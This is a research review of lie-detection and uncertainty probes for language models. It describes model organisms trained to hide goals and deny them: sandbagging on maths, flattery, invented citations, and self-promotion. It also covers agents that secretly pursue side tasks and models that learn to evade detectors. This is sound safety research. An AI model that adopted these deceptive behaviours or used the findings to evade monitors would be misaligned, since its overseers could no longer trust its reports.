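The tester first has to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. One of the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained gave good evidence of this. A user asked it to translate into French a message about going to the bakery and being pleased with the trip. French marks the speaker's gender in such sentences, and the model used the feminine forms "je suis allée" and "contente", although nothing in the message indicated that the user was a woman. When the user asked whether it believed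 they were male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender. A learned habit of denying that it knew the user's gender would not have produced the feminine endings.

This organism is based on an earlier design called Gender Secret, which Liars' Bench also uses. According to Moustafa and colleagues, a denial there counts as a lie if separate tests show that the model knows the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. They also found that the earlier organisms' beliefs were unstable. On new prompts where gender mattered but nobody asked about it, the original female version assumed a male user 23% of the time, and the male version from Liars' Bench did so only 49% of the time. The new organisms assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% when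 built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Even a model with a firm belief may fall short of 100%, because it can often give an acceptable answer without using the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms, which are models trained to show a bad behaviour. In most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that lying requires. The creators of three families had checked only that the bad behaviour appeared, and one of those teams had written that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

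The choice of base model may be part of the problem. Many of the organisms are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama model about four hidden behaviours it did not have, and it falsely reported having them on 17.5–20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. An organism built on Llama may be unable to detect whether it has a hidden goal, in which case its denials are not lies.

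To verify that a model is lying, however, testers must show that it holds a belief it denies. This is already a form of lie detection, so their tests can include only lies that some method can expose.

### Thirteen organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues trained each of seven hidden behaviours into two Qwen models. They dropped one of the 14 resulting models because it did not lie consistently, which left 13 model organisms. Two of the behaviours concern the user's gender. Another is failing mathematics questions in English but answering them normally in other languages. The remaining four are avoiding requests that might increase animal suffering, flattering Anthropic researchers, inventing citations on AI safety, and promoting the model itself under the name "PRISM-4".

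For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described it and told the model to reason about it privately but deny it when asked. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 synthetic questions and some ordinary trivia, had another model edit the responses lightly, and fine-tuned on them without the system prompt. The fine-tuned models therefore resemble prompted models, except that the behaviour is encoded in their weights. A goal that emerged by accident in training might be represented differently.

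Cooney and colleagues' main check on belief was to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that these models write before they answer, and discard any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on reasoning too, so the models might have learned to write it without holding the belief. As a second check, they gave the gender and mathematics organisms unfamiliar tasks that required the belief only implicitly, such as the French translation or a hedge-fund interview puzzle that contained a mathematics problem. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions. Cooney and colleagues did not run this second check on the other four behaviours, so the evidence for belief is weaker there.

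The test itself asked each organism about its hidden behaviour and about similar things it did not do. A gender organism, for example, also had to say whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **Reasoning judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro read the transcript, including the chain of thought, and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a detection.
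- **Apollo probe:** this was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on honest and deceptive system prompts.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** this new probe followed each response with the question "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activation at the yes-or-no answer. Its training examples came from models told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.
- **Unrelated-questions classifier:** this asked 50 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the conversation and used the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". It read no activations.

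They trained the last three separately for each organism and set the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. All three did much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones, as these medians show.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
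| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was barely better than guessing, although its AUROC was 0.75. The threshold set on ordinary chat was evidently wrong for questions about hidden goals. An auditor who set it on the control questions should do better but still make many errors.

The change of subject between the prompted and trained lies could also explain the falls. To test this, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B model the system prompts from the gender organisms. On these prompted lies, the Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51, so both fail on this kind of lie whether or not it comes from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, with an AUROC of 0.90–0.93, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakens this probe. That seems right for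 the gender organisms, but its AUROC fell only moderately, to about 0.83 on the trained versions, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues' later reading of Cooney and colleagues' chart.

The reasoning judge reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, far above the other detectors. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge read that same reasoning, so it always had evidence to find. They acknowledge this bias, which makes the score a poor guide to how the judge would do with a model whose written reasoning didn't reveal its goal.

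EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest that included trained lies, reports similar trouble with linear probes. Each of the five tested ranked examples backwards on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

### Probes trained on many kinds of falsehood

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI reported much better results on seven of the same organisms. They trained on falsehoods that the transcript exposes, such as an assistant misreporting a tool's output, and then tested on lies that it does not expose. The first kind is much easier to collect because nobody has to establish what a particular model believes.

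The FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, some of which were held out from training. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. About three-quarters consist of an existing conversation followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be false, depending on whether the earlier answer was honest, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which word the assistant used. Other models or people wrote almost all of the text, and the probed model only reads it.

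They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The table gives the number of adjustable weights for a Qwen 3.6 27B organism and the median AUROC over eight organisms.

| Probe | What it reads | Weights | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token, with a linear probe at each layer and the results averaged | 31,000 | 0.90 |
| Neural-network ensemble | One token, with a small neural network at each layer and the results averaged | 7.9 million | 0.89 |
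| Covariance probe | Many tokens, using the average of the compressed activations and how their entries vary together | 4.0 million | 0.90 |
| Axial probe | Many tokens, using a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers | 7.6 million | 0.91 |

In the test, each organism was asked whether it had a particular hidden goal, sometimes its own and sometimes another organism's. It denied both, but only the denial of its own goal was a lie. The same words could be a lie from one organism and the truth from another, so lies could not be detected from the visible text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the organism's reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They then subtracted the probe's score for the reply "No" from its score for "Yes" to cancel any bias from the conversation itself.

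They compared the probes with a method that uses no activations. After the same question, they subtracted the organism's log-probability of "Yes" from its log-probability of "No". This method works if "No" becomes more likely relative to "Yes" after a lie than after an honest denial, even if the organism never confesses.

| Organism | Linear ensemble | Axial probe | Model's own log-probabilities |
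|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes a male user | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assumes a female user | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Fails English mathematics | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The axial probe ranked responses well on five of the eight organisms, with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997, but it is not yet reliable for flagging individual lies. With the threshold set to flag at most 2% of each organism's honest denials, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. It caught 94% for the organism that promotes Bird Labs, 17% for the one that promotes itself, and 5% for the one that fails mathematics.

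The log-probabilities did about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and a median of 39% of lies caught, and did much better on the two gender organisms. So on these organisms, the information that a denial is false already affects the model's next-word probabilities, which an auditor can measure without a probe. The unrelated-questions classifier also used yes-or-no probabilities but did no better than chance in Cooney and colleagues' test, so it probably helps to ask about the lie directly.

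### The weak cases

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the organism that fails mathematics may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one. In its reasoning, it tends to write "I am trained to do X" instead of "I do X". An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the previous turn showed the organism getting a mathematics problem wrong, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the example made the model believe it had the goal.

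A simpler explanation for the rise is that once the wrong answer is in the transcript, the denial contradicts something visible, and FIBS trains probes on that kind of falsehood. The AUROC rose on all eight organisms, including those where the probe already did well.

The test kept only denials whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal. If the mathematics organism doesn't hold the belief, as they argue, then its reasoning doesn't reliably show what it believes. This could also make the labels for the other organisms less reliable, since they depend partly on the same kind of evidence.

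A different problem arises when a model has a goal only in some situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth organism to steer users who ask about computer chips towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only when a line in the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. It recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 such questions from enterprise customers and on none from free users. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal.

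The axial probe separated these denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers but 0.745 for free users. The threshold that caught 94% of the enterprise lies flagged 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. This seems reasonable, since the goal doesn't affect the model's behaviour with those users, and it would make the probe's low scores correct. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would miss a goal that affects the same model's behaviour with enterprise customers.

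Auditors also have to get the model to assert something false. A lie detector scores only assertions, as Anthropic points out, and the model organism can recommend Bird Labs without lying.

Released models developed in China offer a more natural test, because they often make false statements about politically sensitive topics. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on these falsehoods in every model tested except the smallest. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which excluded 81–92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so differences in topic may have helped the probes.

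### Why the two studies differ

Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC, so their results look further apart than they are. On the seven shared behaviours, the median AUROC was 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for the axial probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians of 0.74–0.86 at the four deeper layers.

The choice of layer therefore matters a good deal. With the best layer, the simpler probe design accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap between the two studies. The rest could come from the training data, the questions, the honest examples or the base models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate their effects. They also chose the best layer using the test results, which inflates the linear probe's score.

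The 0.94 may also be too high. Unlike the main test, this comparison kept the organism's reasoning in the input, and the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning showed the hidden goal. That selection favoured Cooney and colleagues' reasoning judge and may have helped the axial probe too.

### Do trained lies need more than a linear probe?

Cooney and colleagues recommend going beyond linear probes that read a single layer. The results on the organisms give this only limited support, because the linear ensemble came within 0.01 of the axial probe's median AUROC with a tiny fraction of the weights.

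The design of FIBS makes the linear ensemble's performance more impressive. Let a be +1 if the assistant's first answer was honest and −1 if it was a lie, and let b be +1 if the follow-up reply is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The reply is truthful exactly when ab = +1. Suppose the activation contained only a and b, each along its own direction. A linear probe would then compute

score = w₁a + w₂b.

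The two truthful combinations would score w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂), and the two false ones would score w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂). Both pairs average zero, so no weights and threshold can separate them. A linear probe can succeed only if the model's activations already represent ab, the result of comparing the reply with the conversation. The axial probe could compute ab itself, which is the risk that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure.

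On held-out FIBS transcripts, linear probes on single layers of the largest Qwen model had a mean AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.998 for the axial probe. The model seems to compute much of the comparison itself. The axial probe's large advantage on data like its training data mostly disappeared on the organisms, so some of what it learned probably doesn't transfer to hidden goals.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI agents that were following instructions to secretly pursue a side task. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces for such agents, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of one another on all the larger models except Kimi K3. On that model, the linear ensemble scored 0.89, the neural-network ensemble 0.94, and the covariance and axial probes 0.98. The gap was wider in BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks, where the covariance and axial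 probes scored 0.97–0.99 on Kimi K3 and the two ensembles scored 0.73–0.85.

These averages don't show how the detectors differ at the low false-positive rates a monitor needs. At a 1% false-positive rate in SHADE-Arena, the linear ensemble caught more side-task steps than any other detector on the largest Nemotron model, while the covariance probe was the best of the four on Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen model.

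The more elaborate probes showed their clearest advantage in a test where a hint led models to give answers they didn't believe. Hollinsworth and colleagues established each belief by asking the question ten times without the hint and requiring the same answer every time. With the reasoning removed and thresholds meant to flag 5% of honest responses, neither ensemble caught more than 42% of the lies in any model, while the axial probe caught 53–97% in all but the two models with the fewest active parameters.

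The lies could still have a linear representation. The two ensembles read one token, while the covariance and axial probes read many tokens and combine layers. The linear ensemble may have failed because the evidence lay at other tokens, which would also explain why the neural-network ensemble failed the same test. A linear probe that averaged scores over many tokens would help settle the question, but none of the four works that way. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that many trained lies are linearly readable, but they did not test whether the lies occupy one direction by removing a probe's direction and retraining.

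FAR.AI has since extended the work to a wider range of agent tasks. *SynthDeception* (November 2026) introduces a fully synthetic dataset of realistic scenarios from several domains. It tests how well probes trained on these scenarios detect deception and sabotage, and how the FIBS probes' performance on them changes with model size.

None of the model organisms had been trained to evade the probes. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes how training a model against a lie detector can weaken the detector, because the model may learn to evade it instead of learning to be honest.

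## Uncertainty

A model can give a false answer without lying because it doesn't know the right answer. If a probe detected this before the user saw the answer, the system could check or withhold it. But researchers use "uncertainty" to mean at least four different things, and a probe for one of them can miss the others.

### One question, four kinds of uncertainty

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3 1.7B, when asked who was Chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, answered Konrad Adenauer. The correct answer is Willy Brandt.

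| Kind of uncertainty | How to measure it | In this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the next-token probabilities | Entropy, or the probability of the chosen tokens | Low: the chosen tokens had an average probability of about 0.95 |
| Internal signal that the answer will be wrong | A probe trained on the model's right and wrong answers | A good probe would flag it |
| Recognition that the question has no answer | A probe trained on answerable and unanswerable questions | A good probe would not flag it |
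| Hedging in the text | A person or second model rates the doubt expressed | None |

The entropy of the next-token probabilities is −Σ p(y) log p(y). It is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as probability spreads over more tokens.

Other combinations are also possible. A model that knows the answer may divide its probability between "Willy Brandt", "It was Willy Brandt" and "Brandt", which makes its next token hard to predict even though its answer is not. It may also hedge out of habit and write "I think it was Willy Brandt". A model asked who will be chancellor in 2090 may reply fluently that nobody can know. Some of the refusals Kazei collected had the same probability per token, about 0.95, as the wrong answer about Adenauer.

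### Predicting what a model knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were right as the target. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, the model reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.606 on completing stories.

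The predictions also depended on information in the prompt. The model's predicted probability of knowing the answer was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The probability rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

Such a predictor might only be learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that had learned from different text. On questions that only one of them could answer, each model's average predicted probability of success was 0.46–0.48 for those it got right and 0.41 for those the other got right. A small part of the signal is therefore specific to the model. Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output, so their result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not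 that a linear probe could have read the prediction from the original activations.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, did use linear probes on an unaltered model. They trained them to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. To calculate it, a researcher samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a separate model. If p(Cₖ) is the share of answers in group k, then

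semantic entropy = −Σₖ p(Cₖ) log p(Cₖ).

Suppose seven of ten answers to the chancellor question name Brandt in various wordings, two name Adenauer and one names Kiesinger. The semantic entropy is then about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten named the same person, and 2.30 if each named a different person.

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, whereas the probe needs only a single activation to estimate whether semantic entropy is high or low. Its AUROC is 0.7–0.95, depending on the model and dataset. It works almost as well on an activation from the end of the question, before the model has written anything. In one test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each question along with a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included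 no such passages.

On familiar datasets, these probes predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas accuracy also depends on facts outside it. However, question type explains some of the high scores. One dataset contained many yes–no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could do well on it just by recognising them.

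Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a mathematics question on which a model's sampled answers agreed but were wrong. Semantic uncertainty was low, yet the activation lay near the direction for uncertainty.

### A different vector for each dataset

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, tested whether wrong answers share one internal signal, in which case a probe trained on trivia should also work on mathematics. They used 16 datasets covering trivia, common sense, science, mathematics and code. They had each model predict an answer to every question, recorded its activations h, and labelled the question by whether the prediction was right. For each layer and dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to these labels to get an "uncertainty vector" u and a constant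 b. The score u·h + b predicts whether the model is about to be wrong.

Cohen and colleagues report accuracy at the best layer for each dataset. Averaging their figures over the 16 datasets gives:

| Model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B, "I don't know"-tuned | 0.67 |
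| Qwen 3 14B | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.72 |

These scores are modest and vary a good deal. For the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, they range from 0.58 on a set of mathematics problems to 0.76 on two sets of factual questions. Cohen and colleagues compare them with a baseline of 0.5, which is fair only if a model gets about half the questions right.

Middle layers usually worked best. In Mistral 7B, average accuracy peaked at layer 17 of 32, and across the models the most reliable layers were between half and three-quarters of the way through. Model size made little difference, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did only slightly better than the 1-billion-parameter one.

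Cohen and colleagues argue that training matters more. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, and often to decline questions it can't answer. "I don't know" tuning adds a special token for uncertainty to the vocabulary and trains the model to use it. Cohen and colleagues report that both methods raise average accuracy, move peak accuracy to earlier layers and make the vectors transfer better. But when accuracy is averaged over each dataset's best layer, only Llama improves. The instruction-tuned Qwen is no better than its base model, and the tuned Mistral is slightly worse. Perhaps tuning makes one layer work for more datasets without improving accuracy at each dataset's best layer.

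Before tuning, most vectors performed close to chance on datasets they weren't trained on, and the cosine similarities between vectors were often near zero. The main exceptions were between datasets on the same subject. A vector trained on any of three sets of mathematics problems also worked on the other two, sometimes as well as the vector trained on that set. The pattern was similar for factual questions.

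Poor transfer between datasets counts against a single uncertainty direction, and the algebra used for negated statements shows why. If one direction g carried uncertainty everywhere, a probe trained on any dataset would transfer to the others. Suppose instead that the difference in means between wrong and right answers is g + a in dataset A and g + b in dataset B, where g, a and b are all at right angles to each other. A probe that uses g + a as its direction separates the class means in B by only (g + a)·(g + b) = |g|². Transfer close to chance suggests that g is small compared with the other variation in the activations, and good transfer among mathematics datasets suggests that they share a larger component.

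The failed transfers are better evidence here than the low cosine similarities, because Ying and colleagues found truth probes that transferred almost perfectly even though their ordinary cosine similarity was near zero. But Cohen and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy rather than AUROC, so a threshold that didn't suit the new dataset could explain some of the failures.

It is also unclear whether the separate vectors represent types of uncertainty. Long questions may be harder in one dataset, and questions about obscure people may be harder in another. A probe that learned these cues could predict errors well on its own dataset and fail on others, without detecting any uncertainty in the model.

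### Does the probe read the model or the question?

Kazei's November 2026 study tested for such cues with 784 factual questions, some about well-known facts, some about obscure ones, and some about events after the models' training data ended. The probes read the activation at the end of the question, before the reply. For each probe, Kazei also trained four classifiers only on features of the question, such as its words, length, year and subject. One of these classifiers also used a label for the question's intended difficulty.

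| Prediction for Qwen3 1.7B | Probe | Best classifier without activations |
|---|---|---|
| Will the answer be right? | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Will the model refuse or confabulate? | 89.4% | 82.0% |

Confabulating means giving a wrong answer confidently. The probe for correctness has little or no advantage over a classifier trained without the model's activations. Activations helped more in predicting refusals, where they improved on that classifier by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3 and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the gain was only 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

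Results for correctness were different on two larger trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Using Llama's activations improved on the best question-only classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3 1.7B. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. When Kazei transferred the correctness probes between the three datasets, Llama's kept 81% of its advantage over a constant guess, while those for Qwen3 and Gemma lost all of theirs.

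Kazei suspects that post-training explains the difference between the model families. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but incorrectly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar training. This explanation is plausible, but the families differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet changed this step alone.

Llama's good transfer appears compatible with Cohen and colleagues' results, because Kazei used an instruction-tuned Llama and three datasets of short factual questions, a category within which Cohen and colleagues also found transfer. Together, the two studies suggest that some models have a fairly general signal for "I don't know this fact". There is much less evidence that the same signal covers mistakes in algebra or code.

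### Unanswerable questions and abstention

Some questions can't be answered by anyone, for example because they concern the future or rest on a contradiction. An exploratory 2026 study of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B used 3,369 questions, about a third of them unanswerable. By layer 15, a linear probe could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. A second model classified Llama's responses as answers or abstentions.

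| Question | Abstained | Answered | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 641 | 1,696 | 27% |
| Unanswerable | 252 | 780 | 24% |

Llama abstained slightly more often on the questions that had answers. Some of those abstentions were reasonable, since a question can have an answer that the model doesn't know. But if answerability governed the decision to abstain, Llama should have abstained much more often on the unanswerable ones. The activations are also evidence against this, since the unanswerable questions that Llama answered lay, on average, further towards the unanswerable end of the difference-in-means direction for answerability than those it declined.

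The 97.4% may overstate how well Llama recognises unanswerable questions. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while researchers wrote the unanswerable ones, many of which are hypothetical or matters of opinion. A classifier given only the words might also separate the two sets well, but the study didn't test one, nor did it steer the model along the probe's direction. Still, Llama's abstentions did not follow whatever the probe detected.

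Qwen3 1.7B seems to abstain in response to recent dates. All 147 of its refusals in Kazei's test were on questions about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got 102 of them wrong.

Kazei then steered Qwen3 along its refusal direction at the last token of the question. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding a vector about as large as the activation made 97% of replies begin like a refusal, typically with "As of". Only 30% were refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate.

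Pushing the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. So the direction controls how the reply opens and has little to do with whether the model knows the fact. It also isn't unique, since three directions 50–81° apart had much the same effect, which is consistent with Wollschläger and colleagues' findings on safety refusals. In Gemma, pushes no larger than the activation turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions.

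### Doubt in the text

Hedging looks much more like a single direction than correctness does. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a large Llama model rate how much doubt three smaller models expressed in their answers to factual questions. For each of three datasets, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activations for the questions that drew the least hedging from those for the questions that drew the most. The three directions were very similar from the middle layers onwards. Adding the direction from one dataset made the models hedge more on the other two, and subtracting it made them hedge less.

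This shows that one direction is enough to change hedging, though others may change it too. Kazei's account of refusal may explain the contrast with the uncertainty vectors. A model can produce words of doubt on any subject, so one direction can control them, whereas a correct answer requires a particular fact or calculation.

Hedging is also a poor guide to the other kinds of uncertainty. In Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on a second dataset and only 0.05 on PopQA. Ji and colleagues therefore steered the model to hedge when its semantic entropy was high. Confident false answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of replies on average. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%.

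The best signal of uncertainty may depend on the type of error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that expressed doubt works best for errors where the model's output shows uncertainty. For confabulations, which give no cue in the output, internal representations were the only uncertainty signal that meaningfully helped reduce errors.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) divide doubt into four kinds: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each kind, they start with words for doubt and words for certainty. They use a linear approximation of the model's later layers to find the directions at an earlier layer that would make those words more likely, then subtract the certainty directions from the doubt directions. Adding the resulting directions made a model hesitate even on simple questions. But there are four dimensions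 because the researchers chose four categories, and a final step makes the directions perpendicular, so the method can't show how many dimensions doubt really has.

Braun and colleagues predict errors by multiplying the strength of this signal at the end of the model's reasoning by the average next-token entropy. They treat the two measures as providing different information. The combined score outperformed established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, even after they controlled for reasoning length, which matters because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning.

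In written reasoning, doubt can be hard to read from activations. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, labelled reasoning traces for behaviours such as planning, self-correction and acknowledging uncertainty, and trained linear probes to detect them in two versions of Qwen3 4B. For acknowledging uncertainty, the AUROC was:

| Traces | Thinking version | Instruct version |
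|---|---|---|
| Ending in a correct answer | 0.723 | 0.844 |
| Ending in an incorrect answer | 0.598 | 0.731 |

On the thinking version's incorrect traces, acknowledging uncertainty ranked fifth of the seven behaviours with enough examples to test. The score of 0.598 is inflated because it is the best from five positions in the trace. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that doubt is more distinctive in instruct models because they express it less often. On text benchmarks, acknowledgements of uncertainty appeared in 25–53% of traces from thinking models and 4–10% from the others. The choice of layer may also have lowered the score, since the probes read layer 35 of 36 and Cohen and colleagues found uncertainty easiest to read in the middle layers.

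A better probe for voiced doubt might not help much with detecting errors. When Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems, the thinking model was right about as often when it voiced doubt as when it didn't.

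## Sycophancy and other character traits

A language model can give a wrong answer because the user seems to want it, even when it can produce the right one. Researchers call this sycophancy and often treat it as a character trait, like humour or malice. The term covers different behaviours, such as accepting a user's bad arithmetic and overpraising the user's poem. These two behaviours could share a direction in the model's activations, or they could have largely separate representations.

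### From a description to a vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, an automated way to find a direction for any trait that someone can describe. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, explains how they did this for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The researchers supply the trait's name and a short description. For "evil", the description mentions a clear intent to harm others.
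2. A separate model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". It also writes 40 neutral questions that give the trait a chance to show, such as how to treat animals.
3. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt.
4. The researchers average the activations over answers that show the trait, do the same for answers that don't, and subtract the second average from the first.

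A persona vector is therefore a difference in means. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which builds its vectors in much the same way, kept an answer to a trait-inducing prompt only if its trait rating was above 50, and an answer to the opposing prompt only if the rating was below 50. It then averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, and over answers. Subtracting one mean from the other removes whatever the two sets of answers share, such as language or sentence structure, but not other effects of the prompts. If "evil" prompts also make a model theatrical, the vector will partly represent theatricality.

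The procedure needs little human work, so others have applied it widely. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used it on 240 traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covered 53, including some chosen for clinicians and primary schools.

Chen and colleagues tested persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, using GPT-4.1-mini to score how strongly each answer showed the trait. The more similar the activation at the end of the prompt was to a trait's vector, the more strongly the trait tended to appear in the answer. Subtracting the vector while the model wrote reduced the trait, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better, because it reduced the pressure on the model to learn the trait from the training data.

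In the third test, the researchers predicted the effects of fine-tuning. For eight datasets, they compared the model's activations on its own answers with its activations on the answers it would be trained on. The more closely the difference aligned with a persona vector, the more the trait increased after training. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's personality* quotes the researchers as saying that fine-tuning shifts "strongly correlate" with activation changes along the vectors.

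The fine-tuning correlation seems more informative than the first, because no prompt had to ask for the trait. In the first test, system prompts induced the trait, so the vector may have detected the request rather than the trait itself, much as some deception probes detect an instruction to lie.

A persona vector also depends on how its trait is defined. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines hallucination as fabricating details to appear more knowledgeable. A vector built from that definition may capture deliberate invention but could miss sincere errors, such as the claim that Adenauer was chancellor in 1970. The same paper defines sycophancy as pleasing the user through praise and agreement, which assumes that praise and agreement are parts of a single trait.

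### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested that assumption by separating three behaviours:

- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats a user's false claim, although it gives the right answer to a neutral question.
- Genuine agreement: the model repeats a user's true claim.
- Sycophantic praise: the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true.

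If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model replies "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5", the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and praise. The nine datasets, most of them adapted from Marks and Tegmark, contained arithmetic and simple facts. For each behaviour, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations at the end of the sentence, mainly in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

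In early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly orthogonal to both throughout, and could be used to detect praise by layer 8.

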